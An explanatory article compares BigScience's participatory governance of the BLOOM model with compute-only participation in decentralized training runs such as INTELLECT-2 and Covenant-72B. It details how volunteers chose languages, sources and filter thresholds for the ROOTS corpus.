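# Participatory governance in BigScience and compute-only participation in decentralized training

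## Two ways for outsiders to help build a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Building one takes a huge collection of text, many graphics processors (GPUs) and many human decisions about what the model should learn from and who may use it. Companies make most of these decisions in private. Since 2021, a few projects have opened part of the work to outsiders in two different ways. BigScience, an open research workshop that ran in 2021 and 2022, let outsiders help decide what its model BLOOM would learn from and on what terms people could use it. Decentralized training projects let outsiders supply the machines, training one model over the internet on computers in many places with different owners.

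A linguist who joined one of BigScience's data groups in 2021, probably as a volunteer, could help build the model without using a GPU. If his language was not among the eight the organizers started with, all among the world's most widely spoken, he would need two other fluent speakers to add it. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that any three participants fluent in a further language could add it if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding the processing of the text. The three would list websites and archives to include and, because they could read the results, set the thresholds at which a filter removed spam and garbled text.

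In 2025, people could contribute their own computers to INTELLECT-2, a training run by the company Prime Intellect. Four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model, were enough, according to the company's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*. A contributor installed a program that checked her machine, registered it and waited for an invitation. Her cards then downloaded copies of the model and generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and trusted central machines used those answers to update the model. A formula assigned the problems based on her machine's address and the step number, because workers free to choose might pick easy ones, as Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) explain in *INTELLECT-2*. The software gave her no way to say what the model should learn.

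The linguist takes part in participatory governance, in which people outside the core team help decide what the project builds and under which rules. The GPU owner's role is compute-only participation, which means she contributes hardware and processing time but doesn't help choose the data, the objective or the release. The coordinator is the team that makes those choices and writes the software and the admission rules.

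The location of the hardware doesn't determine who makes decisions about a model. BLOOM had decision-makers in 38 countries but was trained on a single supercomputer near Paris. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang et al., 2025), a survey of decentralized training, defines the field as "resource-driven" and divides it into community-driven and organizational branches according to who owns the pooled hardware. A project can therefore count as community-driven even if one company chooses all the training documents.

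### The projects

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, two French public computing bodies. The two bodies had a supercomputer, Jean Zay, and the talks soon settled on using it to train a very large language model. More than 1,200 people registered for the project. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the organizers' own account, traces direct contributions to 365 of them. The resulting model, BLOOM, came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its training text covers 46 natural and 13 programming languages.

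Prime Intellect has coordinated two of the decentralized runs. Thirty independent providers lent machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). The INTELLECT-2 run further trained QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* (2026) reports that the company has over 6,000 customers and annualized revenue of over $100 million.

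Nous Research develops the Hermes series of open models and a training network named Psyche. Psyche tracks each run and its participants with a program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Psyche's first large run trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Both INTELLECT-1 and Consilience were trained in whitelisted runs, in which the coordinator approves each contributor.

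Covenant AI made joining more open. Its March 2026 model, Covenant-72B, was permissionless, meaning that anyone who met the technical rules could join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 contributors did. The rules were demanding, since each contributor needed at least eight B200 data-centre GPUs. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, describes the model as one that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looked a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

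### How a model comes to have values

A model's values are the stable tendencies in what it represents, favours, refuses and assumes. Nobody writes them down in one place. They build up over four stages of work, and at each stage people could have chosen differently.

The work starts with data selection. A team gathers text, much of it from the web, then filters it and removes duplicates. Filtering can remove more than developers intend; Le Scao and colleagues cite a case in which a list of blocked words, meant to remove pornography, also suppressed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English. In another case, developers treated outgoing links on the discussion site Reddit as a sign of quality, and models trained on the result gave priority to US-centric views. Every project must also decide which languages to include. Nous made that decision alone for Consilience. It combined three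 public collections and removed some less common languages from one of them, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*.

Pre-training comes next and uses most of the computing power. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a text *x* of *T* tokens the probability

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the parameters so that the collected texts become more probable. The formula has no term for truth or fairness. An assumption that runs all through the data simply becomes a likely continuation.

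The team still decides what the model trains on in its final phase. Many teams finish with "annealing", a short phase on selected material. Covenant AI's annealing phase was about 27 per cent instruction text, and the rest was code, mathematics, synthetic web pages and ordinary web text. Nous made a judgement about what sort of model is worth having when it decided to release Consilience first without annealing. It reasoned that annealing makes a model more usable but may constrain its creativity, and it decided to release an annealed version afterwards.

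After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. In fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of tasks with good answers. BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM on prompts for 83 datasets in 46 languages to make a second model, BLOOMZ. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Prime Intellect's rule for INTELLECT-2 rewarded correct mathematics, working code and answers close to a requested length. It did not score tone, politics or safety, so the model presumably kept much of QwQ-32B's behavior in those areas.

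BigScience published BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which permits broad use but forbids 13 kinds of use and applies the same limits to derived models. Covenant AI chose an Apache licence, a common open-source licence that does not restrict the purposes a model is used for. A licence does not change the model's parameters, so the model gives the same answers whether or not a user obeys it. It is part of a model's values only in the broad sense that it sets which uses the makers accept. Publishing the parameters, also called weights, lets others make a separate version (a fork) without the original team's consent.

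### Influence, and three things that resemble it

A participant has influence over a decision if the outcome would have been different had the participant held a different view and everything else stayed the same. Suppose the linguist's language has exactly three willing speakers and would have been left off the list if any one of them had opposed including it. Each of them then has influence. With ten willing speakers, no single refusal would change the outcome, though the ten together still decide it. The test therefore has to cover groups as well as individuals, because otherwise a well-attended meeting would appear to have no influence.

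Contribution is the labour, code, text or machine time a person puts in. Credit is the recognition or payment they get in return. Le Scao and colleagues name hundreds of people under headings such as datasets and engineering, and Prime Intellect keeps a ledger of each worker's contributions, but neither record shows whose opinion changed anything. Access is the ability to see the work, join it or use its results. All of the roughly 1,200 BigScience registrants could join its communication channels, and anyone can download Covenant-72B, including people who contributed nothing to it.

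Covenant-72B is also the clearest case of a large contribution without influence. Each update of the model combined work from an average of 16.9 contributors, so an owner whose work was included in every round would have supplied roughly one seventeenth of the pre-training. The system assigned each owner data to train on, and gave a negative score if the owner's update improved the model more on other data than on the assigned data. An owner who thought the model needed more Swahili, and trained on Swahili instead, would have risked that penalty.

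Contributors could not have gained influence by leaving, either. An average of 24 submitted work in each round, deliberately more than the system used, so that others could replace anyone who left. The overall number of contributors did matter. When participation ran low midway through training, the team extended the schedule to reach the planned amount of text. But the shortage would have had the same effect whatever the absent contributors thought of the model.

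The linguist and his two colleagues are the opposite case. Their work on one language was very small compared with the training of BLOOM, which took over a million hours of computing on Jean Zay. Yet under the three-speaker rule, their willingness determined whether that language went into the training data. The decision was still a small one for BLOOM, since Kikuyu makes up about 360 kilobytes of the 1.6 terabytes in ROOTS, the text collection that BigScience assembled.

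### What the projects say they are for

Akiki and colleagues contrast BigScience with what they call a "train first, ask questions later" approach, in which ethics and governance become damage control after a model's release. They objected that companies trained the largest models privately, without oversight from the wider research community or the people the technology was most likely to hurt. BigScience's application for computing time listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. Le Scao and colleagues add that when developers put their own definitions of performance ahead of effects on society, the developers' values prevail over users' values.

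The BigScience organizers estimated that a few modelling groups, the engineers and a filtered web collection would have been enough to train a multilingual model. They included many more people for the sake of responsibility and inclusion. The case for BigScience was that people from many fields and countries would raise the hard questions before training began.

Nous Research has a similar worry about concentrated power but draws a different conclusion. It argues that if only large corporations can afford the hardware, their systems will almost certainly follow "a closed entity's vision for 'alignment'" (the fit between an AI system's behaviour and somebody's intentions or values). It promises that Psyche will lead to models that "aren't controlled by any single entity". An earlier company post, *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human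 ability, should serve individual agency, and that its development should not rest with "a few corporations and oligarchs". After the first Consilience run, the company's *The Next Phase of Psyche* defined its one mission in terms of quality and distribution, as being to "open-source and distribute the world's best intelligence".

In such statements, "controlled" may refer to who can halt a run, who can withdraw a model after release, or who picks the data and the scoring rule. Scattered hardware affects who can halt a run, and an open licence affects who can withdraw the model. Who picks the data and the scoring rule depends on how a project makes its decisions, and a project can spread its hardware over five countries without changing that.

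Prime Intellect initially promised outsiders more than a chance to supply hardware. It told Fortune (2024) that anyone would be able to "contribute compute, capital, and code" and share in the ownership and benefits of the models. By 2026 it described its aim as building "superintelligence in the open" and was inviting customers to train their own models.

Covenant AI speaks of democratizing participation. Lidin and colleagues saw the whitelist as the main shortcoming of earlier runs, so by participation they mean supplying computing power. The company's founder, Sam Dare, believes more broadly that no single entity should control the training of AI models. He applied this principle to Bittensor, the blockchain network for AI work that had hosted Covenant-72B, when Covenant AI left it in April 2026. Dare called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", as The Block's *'It is decentralization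 theatre'* (2026) reported. He alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves still held effective control and had cut off the token payments to Covenant's part of the network. Steeves responded indirectly and did not address the allegations.

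## How BigScience was organized and how it made decisions

### From a grant application to a workshop

The founders of BigScience settled a few large matters before outsiders could join. Wolf and his counterparts at GENCI and IDRIS started with the Jean Zay supercomputer, which went into service at IDRIS in 2019. An extension in 2020 raised its peak speed by about three quarters and made it more useful for AI. It had 2,696 V100 graphics processors (GPUs) when Tunstall (2021) presented the project. Researchers from Hugging Face, French universities and French companies soon joined the talks, and in February 2021 they applied for 5 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one processor running for one hour). That was about a fifth of what Jean Zay's GPUs could supply in a year.

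BigScience's *Short history* calls the French participants the "founding members". They opened the project to researchers in other countries after submitting the application. The approval, on 19 April, covered the first half of the project. Most people therefore joined after the founders had chosen the machine and decided to build a language model with about 100 billion parameters.

Akiki and colleagues describe approaching grassroots groups, advocacy organizations, national libraries and universities while the project's goals were still taking shape. They told each one where they thought its expertise would fit, and most agreed to a video call. In *Social Context of LLMs* (2022), Jernite, Ilić and three other Hugging Face staff members wrote that this outreach started early because they wanted the people affected to help choose the data, the tests and the project's priorities.

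Once more than 200 people had joined, the organizers set the project up as a one-year research workshop, a format they considered inclusive and flexible. BigScience's *Introduction* explains that they modeled it on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where large international collaborations build equipment that a whole field then uses.

The workshop started with ten proposed working groups, which matched the skills and interests of the people already there. Participants could start others, and the number grew to 30. Some of the new groups, such as those on biomedical text, historical documents and mathematical proofs, had little to do with BLOOM. Akiki and colleagues allowed this to avoid "helicopter research", in which a few institutions from elsewhere direct and own the work on a community's language. Participants were supposed to get something they could use themselves.

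### Committees and chairs

In its early organization document, BigScience divided its steering committee into two parts. The scientific part consisted of everyone who had joined, about 260 people at the time, and could give non-binding advice on any scientific or organizational question. Under the rules in BigScience's *Working Groups*, every newcomer became an adviser by default and was expected to read a newsletter every two weeks and send feedback. Members of the scientific part also had one useful right, to propose new working groups.

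The other part, the public infrastructure committee, had real power over a narrow area. It brought together the people with a stake in Jean Zay and could veto, by a two-thirds majority, decisions about how the project used the machine or what data passed through it. Its task was to keep the project within the rules for a public facility and to make sure the facility's other users benefited. Its power over data was potentially broad, since all the training text had to pass through Jean Zay. Akiki and colleagues write frankly about the workshop's difficulties and mention no veto, so the committee may never have needed one. Speakers of the languages in the model, and people whose writing went into it, had no comparable right and had to rely on argument.

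The organization committee, which consisted of all the working groups, made the day-to-day decisions. Participants joined a group by adding their names to a shared document, and were expected to have some time and some interest or expertise. Each group had one or more chairs, who organized its decisions, wrote regular summaries for everyone else and met with the other groups' chairs.

Chairs also had to produce a minimal version of their group's work if nobody else joined. For the data groups, BigScience's example was gathering text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Without volunteers, BLOOM would probably have been trained on text like this.

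People mostly became chairs by volunteering. Existing chairs could accept or refuse additional ones, and the group that organized the workshop voted when a decision was needed. The project's leaders, Wolf in particular, could also ask people not to become chairs, or to step down, if they seemed to be putting in too little work. BigScience put the success of the project ahead of individual wishes and warned volunteers to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness".

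Wolf was General Chair of the workshop, and he also belonged to the organizing group and co-chaired the group that prepared the model's release. Yacine Jernite, who oversaw the data groups, and Victor Sanh, one of two people overseeing the modelling groups, came from the Hugging Face team that had worked on the grant application. The chairs below that level came from a wider mix of organizations. For example, Julien Launay of the French company LightOn and Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, ran the architecture group.

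### How the consensus rule worked

BigScience made most decisions by consensus, which did not require unanimity. According to Akiki and colleagues, a group could go ahead once it had addressed all concerns from participants whom the decision directly affected or who had relevant expertise. The group could presumably address a concern by answering it, without accepting it. The rule gave no particular weight to the number of people who objected, so a specialist's good point about tokenization counted for more than a vague dislike of the plan shared by 50 participants.

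Decisions usually began in writing. Every participant could read the working documents in a shared folder, and members of the responsible group could edit them. People raised concerns in the comments or on Slack, a chat service, and settled many technical questions on GitHub, where programmers discuss and review code changes. The organizers put writing first so that people in different time zones could take part. Chairs from all the groups held a call every two weeks and were responsible for making sure that people elsewhere in the project knew about decisions that concerned them. Live meetings worked better for subtle disagreements but were hard to schedule across continents.

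The project had access to the Jean Zay supercomputer for a limited period, so the training text had to be ready by a certain date. Ideally the data groups would have worked in sequence, first setting rules for handling data, then searching for sources, then processing and analyzing the data. They had to do much of this in parallel, "with more or less success", as Akiki and colleagues put it.

### Choosing the languages

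People outside the founding team changed BigScience's choice of languages. The group that dealt with data sources and representativeness was responsible for this choice. The organizers first invited fluent speakers of the eight starting languages to join.

Language communities then recommended a wider list. The organizers expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, a family spoken across much of Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages of South Asia. *BLOOM* places 21 of the model's 46 natural languages in the Niger-Congo family, but together these supplied only about 0.4 gigabytes of the 1.6 terabytes of text. A later rule let three fluent participants add a language if they were willing to do the work.

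That condition about doing the work mattered. German is missing from BLOOM's official list, although it was second only to English in the workshop's closing survey and it seems very likely that BigScience had three German speakers. In *BLOOM training languages inconsistencies*, an online discussion among participants, Niklas asked how to define a training language, since some German and Japanese had probably slipped into the data by accident. A colleague replied that the project counted only the languages it had set out to include, for which participants who knew the language chose sources and decided how to process them. German and Japanese had not been handled this way.

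So a small group could change the list of languages if its members had the time. A speaker who thought German belonged in the model but could not spend weeks on it had no vote. This rule suited a volunteer project. The organizers also favored it because automatic tools for identifying languages often produce poor collections when nobody involved can read the results.

The list of languages stayed open after BLOOM's release, though less formally. When Anthony asked about Dutch in *Pipeline of additional languages to be supported by BLOOM*, he was told that German, Russian and Thai were under way and that experiments with Guarani, Amharic and Afrikaans were still running. The team had left out Dutch for the time being because a published survey classed it as well resourced.

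### Choosing the architecture

The architecture group had a more technical job, and far fewer people could raise an expert objection. It had to choose which version of the Transformer to build, the neural network design behind most large language models. About 100 people had signed up for the group. Nineteen of them are authors of its main paper, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), and eight of those list Hugging Face as their affiliation.

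The budget in the title was fixed at a million hours on A100 processors, so the group could not try many designs at full size. Instead, it tested existing ideas on models with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of BLOOM's size. For each option, it trained a model and measured its average accuracy on 27 tasks without giving it worked examples. Random guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

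One test compared ways of giving a model the position of each word in a text. The most successful, ALiBi, gives words less weight the further away they are. It scored 43.7 per cent, against 41.7 for the next best method and 41.2 for a model with no position information. Ofir Press, who had helped invent ALiBi, was a member of the group, which shows how expertise could influence decisions in BigScience. But his method had to win a test that anyone could inspect, because the group published its models, code and weekly meeting notes.

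Another choice looks worse in hindsight. The group chose the standard component, GELU, for BLOOM even though an alternative, SwiGLU, scored slightly better (42.95 to 42.79), because SwiGLU seemed to slow down training. Further tests showed that most of the slowdown came from a layer size that did not suit the hardware, and the group recommended SwiGLU for future models.

The group also measured how training in many languages affected performance in English. A model trained on 13 languages scored 38.55 per cent on the English tasks, compared with 41.72 per cent for one trained only on English. The gap is more than a third of the English model's lead over random guessing. This would have been a strong argument against a multilingual model if the aim had been the highest score on these tasks, but BigScience went ahead because making one was a large part of its purpose.

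The technical decisions still relied heavily on English. The group compared its position methods on models trained on English text and scored them on English tasks, so the results didn't show which design worked best for a language such as Yoruba. Le Scao and colleagues later looked at other languages and found, for instance, that models with fewer than a billion parameters got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, probably because they were too small to handle so many languages. That was a reason to build a large model, but it was little help in choosing a design.

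Their tests of training data are also relevant to the fallback plan for the data groups. A model trained on the Pile, a mixture of web pages and selected sources such as academic papers, scored 42.79 per cent. One trained on C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, scored 42.77 per cent, and one trained on OSCAR, also from Common Crawl, scored about a point lower. Judged by English scores alone, a well-filtered web collection would have done almost as well as a carefully assembled one. That small difference could hardly have justified the work of hundreds of volunteers by itself, and the organizers did not rely on it to justify the work.

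### Hugging Face and the deadlines

Reaching consensus took time, and Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that the bottom-up project had trouble making decisions and meeting fixed dates. Hugging Face often solved these problems by committing its own resources, and the organizers think it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved what it did without them.

They do not list the occasions, but some of this help was probably ordinary labour, such as finishing a task that volunteers had left half done, and some may have meant settling a disagreement. The two are hard to separate, because the person who finishes a job just before a deadline also makes any remaining choices. Once there is no time left to object, a consensus rule no longer protects objectors, and the result depends on who is available to do the work. At BigScience, that was often a Hugging Face employee.

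The partners were open about Hugging Face's role. GENCI (2022) described the operation as "orchestrated by Hugging Face". In CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, Wolf said he was thrilled that Hugging Face had found the support it needed in France. Participants also held their conversations in the company's own Slack, which they joined as guests.

### Who took part

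The 365 people with a traceable contribution made up about 30 per cent of the roughly 1,200 who registered. Some of the others may also have contributed in ways that left no trace in the code, the data or the papers, such as by talking a working group out of a bad idea.

Counts of the countries represented in BigScience vary. *NLP needs to be open*, a VentureBeat article by participants, gave 45 when the project had just over 500 researchers, and Jernite and colleagues later gave 60. Akiki and colleagues counted 38 by mapping where 308 contributors lived. GENCI applied that figure to all 1,200 participants, which probably understates how many countries the people who signed up lived in and overstates how many people were counted. The largest group lived in the United States, even though the project began in France. Akiki and colleagues name three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana,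 which is a short list for a model with 21 Niger-Congo languages, although the map shows where people lived and not where they came from.

The organizers also surveyed participants at the end, and 24 people answered. Most had a background in computer science, often combined with another subject such as linguistics, statistics or law, and most said they had worked mainly with other computer scientists. The majority took part without pay. They rated the project highly, and almost 70 per cent, or about 16 people, said they would join a follow-up.

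Twenty-four answers are too few to support strong conclusions. Even in a random sample of the 365 contributors, the 70 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction. The sample was probably not random, because people who had drifted away or left annoyed had less reason to fill in a form. The complaints may be more informative than the praise, since they came from people who mostly liked the project.

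Respondents were happy with communication within their working groups but much less happy with communication between groups. The consensus rule depended on communication between groups because it relied on chairs to warn other groups about decisions. People who joined late had trouble navigating the many groups and channels, and some respondents disliked the dominance of English. When asked what they would change, most wanted a chance to join earlier, more funding and a bit more steering, which the project had tried hard to avoid.

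### How open the workshop was

BigScience was open to professionals, both researchers from universities and companies and people with expertise relevant to the social side of the project, according to BigScience's *How to join*. The organizers told people who wanted to learn about AI that the workshop was not a good place for it, because it had no mentoring programme, and pointed them to a mailing list for public events. Everyone who joined filled in a form and signed a code of conduct, according to BigScience's *Participants*. A retired teacher who spoke excellent Wolof might have been admitted for that knowledge, but the rules were not written with such people in mind.

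Access to the Jean Zay supercomputer was even tighter because French national restrictions applied to it. Members of the engineering group could discuss how to train the model even if they weren't allowed to log in.

The work was unpaid, which also limited who took part. The organizers write that people joined because they believed in the project or hoped it would lead to a job, a publication or useful contacts. Those rewards are worth more to a young machine-learning researcher than to a lawyer or a librarian, which may help explain why so many participants were computer scientists. The organizers did try to spread the leading roles more widely, and asked participants what would make it easier to serve as chairs.

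BigScience never became a legal entity, so it could not pay people. The question of forming one came up several times, but the organizers decided against it, partly because it would have taken too long for a project of about a year and a half. They also thought an informal collaboration was easier to join. An engineer at a technology company could take part as an individual, whereas joining an established consortium might have required asking for approval from every level of management.

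The decision made it harder for some companies with cautious legal departments to let their employees join, because the organization did not formally exist. BigScience also could not hire anyone or pay licence fees for texts, and it depended on Hugging Face for staff, including two programme managers. The arrangement probably brought in more volunteers but also left Hugging Face with more of the control, because nobody else in the project had employees to assign.

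The last workshop took place on 27 May 2022, a few weeks before BLOOM came out. Several working groups carried on for a while, and two follow-up projects started: BigCode for programming languages and BigLAM for libraries, archives and museums.

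## How BigScience chose and governed its training data

Four BigScience working groups built ROOTS, the text collection used to train BLOOM. They dealt with finding and preparing text, privacy, the law in different countries, and governance, meaning who would control the data and who could use it. ROOTS contains 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants chose and documented the sources of 62 per cent of the text. The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, a large set of web pages taken from Common Crawl.

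BigScience first chose which languages to include. By autumn 2021 the list had grown to 12 languages and language families, plus programming languages. The data groups also wanted text from the different places where people speak each language, such as Spanish from Latin America as well as Spain.

### Cataloguing the sources

BigScience started by collecting descriptions of possible sources, which participants entered in an online form. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) explains that this let the other data groups plan how to store and process the texts. Somebody entering a newspaper, for instance, gave its languages, the region its writers came from, the organization in charge and a way to contact it. The form also asked for the licence, the rough amount of text and whether the text contained personal information.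 The default answer on personal information was yes, and anyone who answered no had to give a reason, such as that the text was fiction. A second participant could check and correct the entry.

The groups ran public online events, each lasting one to six hours, between October and December 2021 to fill the catalogue. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, helped with the event on African languages, Machine Learning Tokyo with the one on Asian languages, and LatinX in AI with the one on Latin American Spanish. Other events covered Basque and English. In all, 41 people added sources, fewer than the organizers had wanted, and most seem to have already belonged to BigScience or a partner organization.

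The plan relied on people describing sources in languages they knew. Of the eleven participants who answered a survey afterwards, six had added sources only for languages they spoke well. Three others had added sources covering almost all of the project's languages, most of which they did not know.

By 14 December the catalogue had 192 entries. About half were original sources such as newspapers and websites, a third were already processed datasets, and the rest were organizations that might hold text. English and Spanish together made up about half of the target languages recorded, partly because of who took part. Contributors reported personal information in at least 44 per cent of the entries and ruled it out in only 13 per cent. More than a third of the entries had no licence information, and one in eight did not name anyone in charge of the source. These gaps would have made it hard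 to ask for permission. The catalogue later grew to 252 entries, with at least 21 for each language category.

### Obtaining the text

At another open event, volunteers began loading the texts onto Hugging Face's hosting site as datasets, which the team later converted to a common format. A few people did much of this work. Albert Villanova del Moral of Hugging Face integrated the most datasets, and Christopher Akiki of Leipzig University integrated more than a hundred, while several others integrated one each.

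The team collected website text by "pseudo-crawling", which meant retrieving pages from 18 Common Crawl snapshots made in 2020 and 2021 instead of visiting the sites itself. It started with the homepages listed in the catalogue and added 456 sites that participants had proposed separately, to widen the geographical range of the text. After removing duplicates, it had 614 sites. Some were missing from the archive or had no usable pages, and the team later dropped every site with less than two megabytes of clean text, which left 147 datasets.

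These datasets supplied about 39 gigabytes, or 2.4 per cent of ROOTS, but their share varied widely by language. They provided 17 per cent of the Spanish text and, from just five sites, 46 per cent of the Swahili. The 22 English sites provided less than 1 per cent of the English text. A participant's suggestion of a good site could therefore change the training text far more in Swahili than in English.

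The team cleaned each dataset with a tool that displayed pages before and after every step, and native speakers helped adjust the steps. In one case, cleaning cut a dataset from a single website to seven megabytes. The software deleted lines that appeared on several pages, because they were usually menus or adverts. But the website had changed its page addresses over time, so the archive held the same articles more than once and the software deleted much of their text. When the team removed the duplicate pages first, the dataset came to 134 megabytes.

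At least one mistake remained in the training data. Because of a bug, the team kept only the GPL-licensed code from GitHub, although nobody had intended to select code by its licence. The GPL requires people who distribute modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms.

Together, these sources were still about a third short of the text BigScience needed to make the best use of its computing time, which was one reason for adding OSCAR. The other was that earlier models had relied heavily on Common Crawl, and BLOOM would have been hard to compare with them if it had used none. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that adding OSCAR conflicted with the project's values of consent and privacy, since it is nearly impossible to identify the individual authors in a web crawl and ask for their consent.

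The same objection applies to part of the other 62 per cent, because participants chose some web collections whole and nobody selected the individual pages. WuDao, a Chinese collection of web text, supplied a significant part of the Chinese data, and several of the Catalan and Basque datasets were also web crawls.

### How speakers set the filters

BigScience ran OSCAR through a series of filters to remove spam, pornography and machine-generated pages meant to attract search engines. Each filter scored every page and removed those on the wrong side of a threshold. Native speakers set the thresholds with a tool that showed the effect on real pages. BigScience used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which it could get thresholds from native speakers, so it took no OSCAR text in Tamil, Telugu or any of the Niger-Congo languages.

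One filter measured how repetitive a page was. It broke the text into overlapping sequences of *n* characters, with native speakers helping to choose *n* for their language, and counted how often each sequence occurred. If a page has *N* different sequences, with counts $c_1 \ge c_2 \ge \dots \ge c_N$, its repetition ratio is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}, \qquad k = \lfloor \sqrt{N} \rfloor.$$

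*r* is the share of all sequences on the page made up of the *k* most common ones, where *k* is the square root of *N*, rounded down.

Laurençon and colleagues give the example "ok_ok_good_ok" with *n* = 3. It has 11 three-character sequences, of which nine are different, so *k* is 3. The sequences "ok_" and "_ok" occur twice each and the others once. The three highest counts add up to 5, so the ratio is 5/11, or about 45 per cent.

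The square root makes the measure work for pages of different lengths. If *k* were always 1, short pages would score too high, because a single sequence makes up a large part of them. Counting every sequence that occurs at least twice would penalize long pages, since any long text repeats some sequences.

A more realistic case is a page that repeats a 25-character advert 100 times. With *n* = 10, it has about 25 different sequences, each occurring roughly 100 times, and the top five make up about 20 per cent of the total. A page of the same length with no repeated sequences would score about 2 per cent. Ordinary writing repeats a little, so a speaker had to look at examples and decide how much repetition to allow.

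Other filters depended on knowledge of the language. One looked for small grammatical words, such as "the" and "of" in English, because lists of search keywords contain few of them. Another used a simple language model trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles to find text that did not resemble natural language. Speakers set its threshold loosely so that the collection would not sound too much like Wikipedia.

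The pornography filter required a more obvious value judgement. Speakers received lists of words and kept only those always used in a sexual context. They removed from the lists words with medical or everyday uses, all insults, and all words for race or sexual orientation. This guarded against the loss of LGBTQ+ text that an earlier block list had caused, but a page full of insults could also pass if it wasn't pornographic. The filter removed about 1 per cent of the documents in each language.

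Together, the filters removed 17 per cent of the English documents, 5 per cent of the Basque and 49 per cent of the Bengali. Much of the difference probably came from the quality of the web pages in each language, but some may have come from the choices of the people who set the thresholds. Laurençon and colleagues credit one contributor with helping to choose the settings for Basque, one for Bengali and two for Chinese, so one person's idea of acceptable writing could affect a lot of text.

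The filters did not check facts. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues built a search engine for the collection, described in *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023), and found at least five passages from OSCAR containing the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. They also found text in Danish and Ukrainian, which were not among the project's languages.

### Duplicates and personal data

BigScience removed repeated text from OSCAR because models are more likely to memorize passages that appear many times in their training data. Its first method compared compact fingerprints of the documents and found that about 0.7 per cent were near duplicates. This method wrongly matched some long documents, so the team searched those over 6,000 characters for long shared passages. On average, almost 22 per cent of the data was duplicated.

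Personal information was harder to deal with. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite and colleagues describe a lively discussion between several working groups about what to remove, which tested the project's consensus process. The groups wanted to protect people's privacy, but the model also had to learn how people write numbers and dates. They settled on rules that found email addresses, social media handles, IP addresses and identifiers such as phone and credit card numbers, and replaced them with placeholders. The rules did not cover names. BigScience applied the rules only to OSCAR, which it considered the greatest privacy risk, even though contributors had reported personal information in many of the catalogued sources.

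The privacy group had been working on a more thorough way to detect personal information. In a two-month event, 55 participants created or labelled examples in nine languages, including Yoruba and Swahili. The project also produced software that could search for names in over 100 languages and check the results by translating the text. BigScience didn't use this software on ROOTS because there was too much text, the team could not fully assess how the changes would affect the model, and the computing schedule left too little time.

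### What ended up in ROOTS

The finished collection covers its 59 natural and programming languages very unevenly. The table gives the sizes Laurençon and colleagues report for the largest languages and three of the smaller ones.

| Language | Gigabytes | Share of ROOTS |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 485.0 | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261.0 | 16.2% |
| French | 208.2 | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175.1 | 10.9% |
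| Programming languages (13) | 174.7 | 10.8% |
| Portuguese | 79.3 | 4.9% |
| Arabic | 74.9 | 4.6% |
| Swahili | 0.24 | 0.015% |
| Yoruba | 0.09 | 0.006% |
| Chitumbuka | 0.00017 | 0.00001% |

Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries, has the least text in ROOTS, at 170,360 bytes, or about the length of a very short novel. ROOTS contains 2.8 million times as much English. The only source listed for Chitumbuka is Wikipedia, so the events for finding new sources seem to have added nothing in this language.

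Listing more sources didn't necessarily produce much more text. In December 2021 the catalogue had 29 entries for Vietnamese and 29 for the Niger-Congo languages. Vietnamese ended up with about 44 gigabytes, roughly 100 times as much as all the Niger-Congo languages combined. OSCAR accounts for some of this gap, and most of the rest probably comes from differences in how much digital text exists in each language.

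The text within each language was also uneven. A collection of United Nations documents makes up almost 11 per cent of the Arabic text and almost 10 per cent of the Spanish, according to *roots_en_uncorpus*, BigScience's page for part of that collection. Diplomats' Arabic differs greatly from what people speak at home in Cairo or Casablanca. Laurençon and colleagues accept that their reliance on digitized collections gave too much weight to privileged speakers and language varieties.

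### The plan for governing the data

*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed a network of institutions around the world that would hold texts and let researchers use them under contract. The governance group wanted to avoid both the secrecy common at companies, which prevents outsiders from examining the data, and the unrestricted copying common in open projects, which makes it impossible to take a text back.

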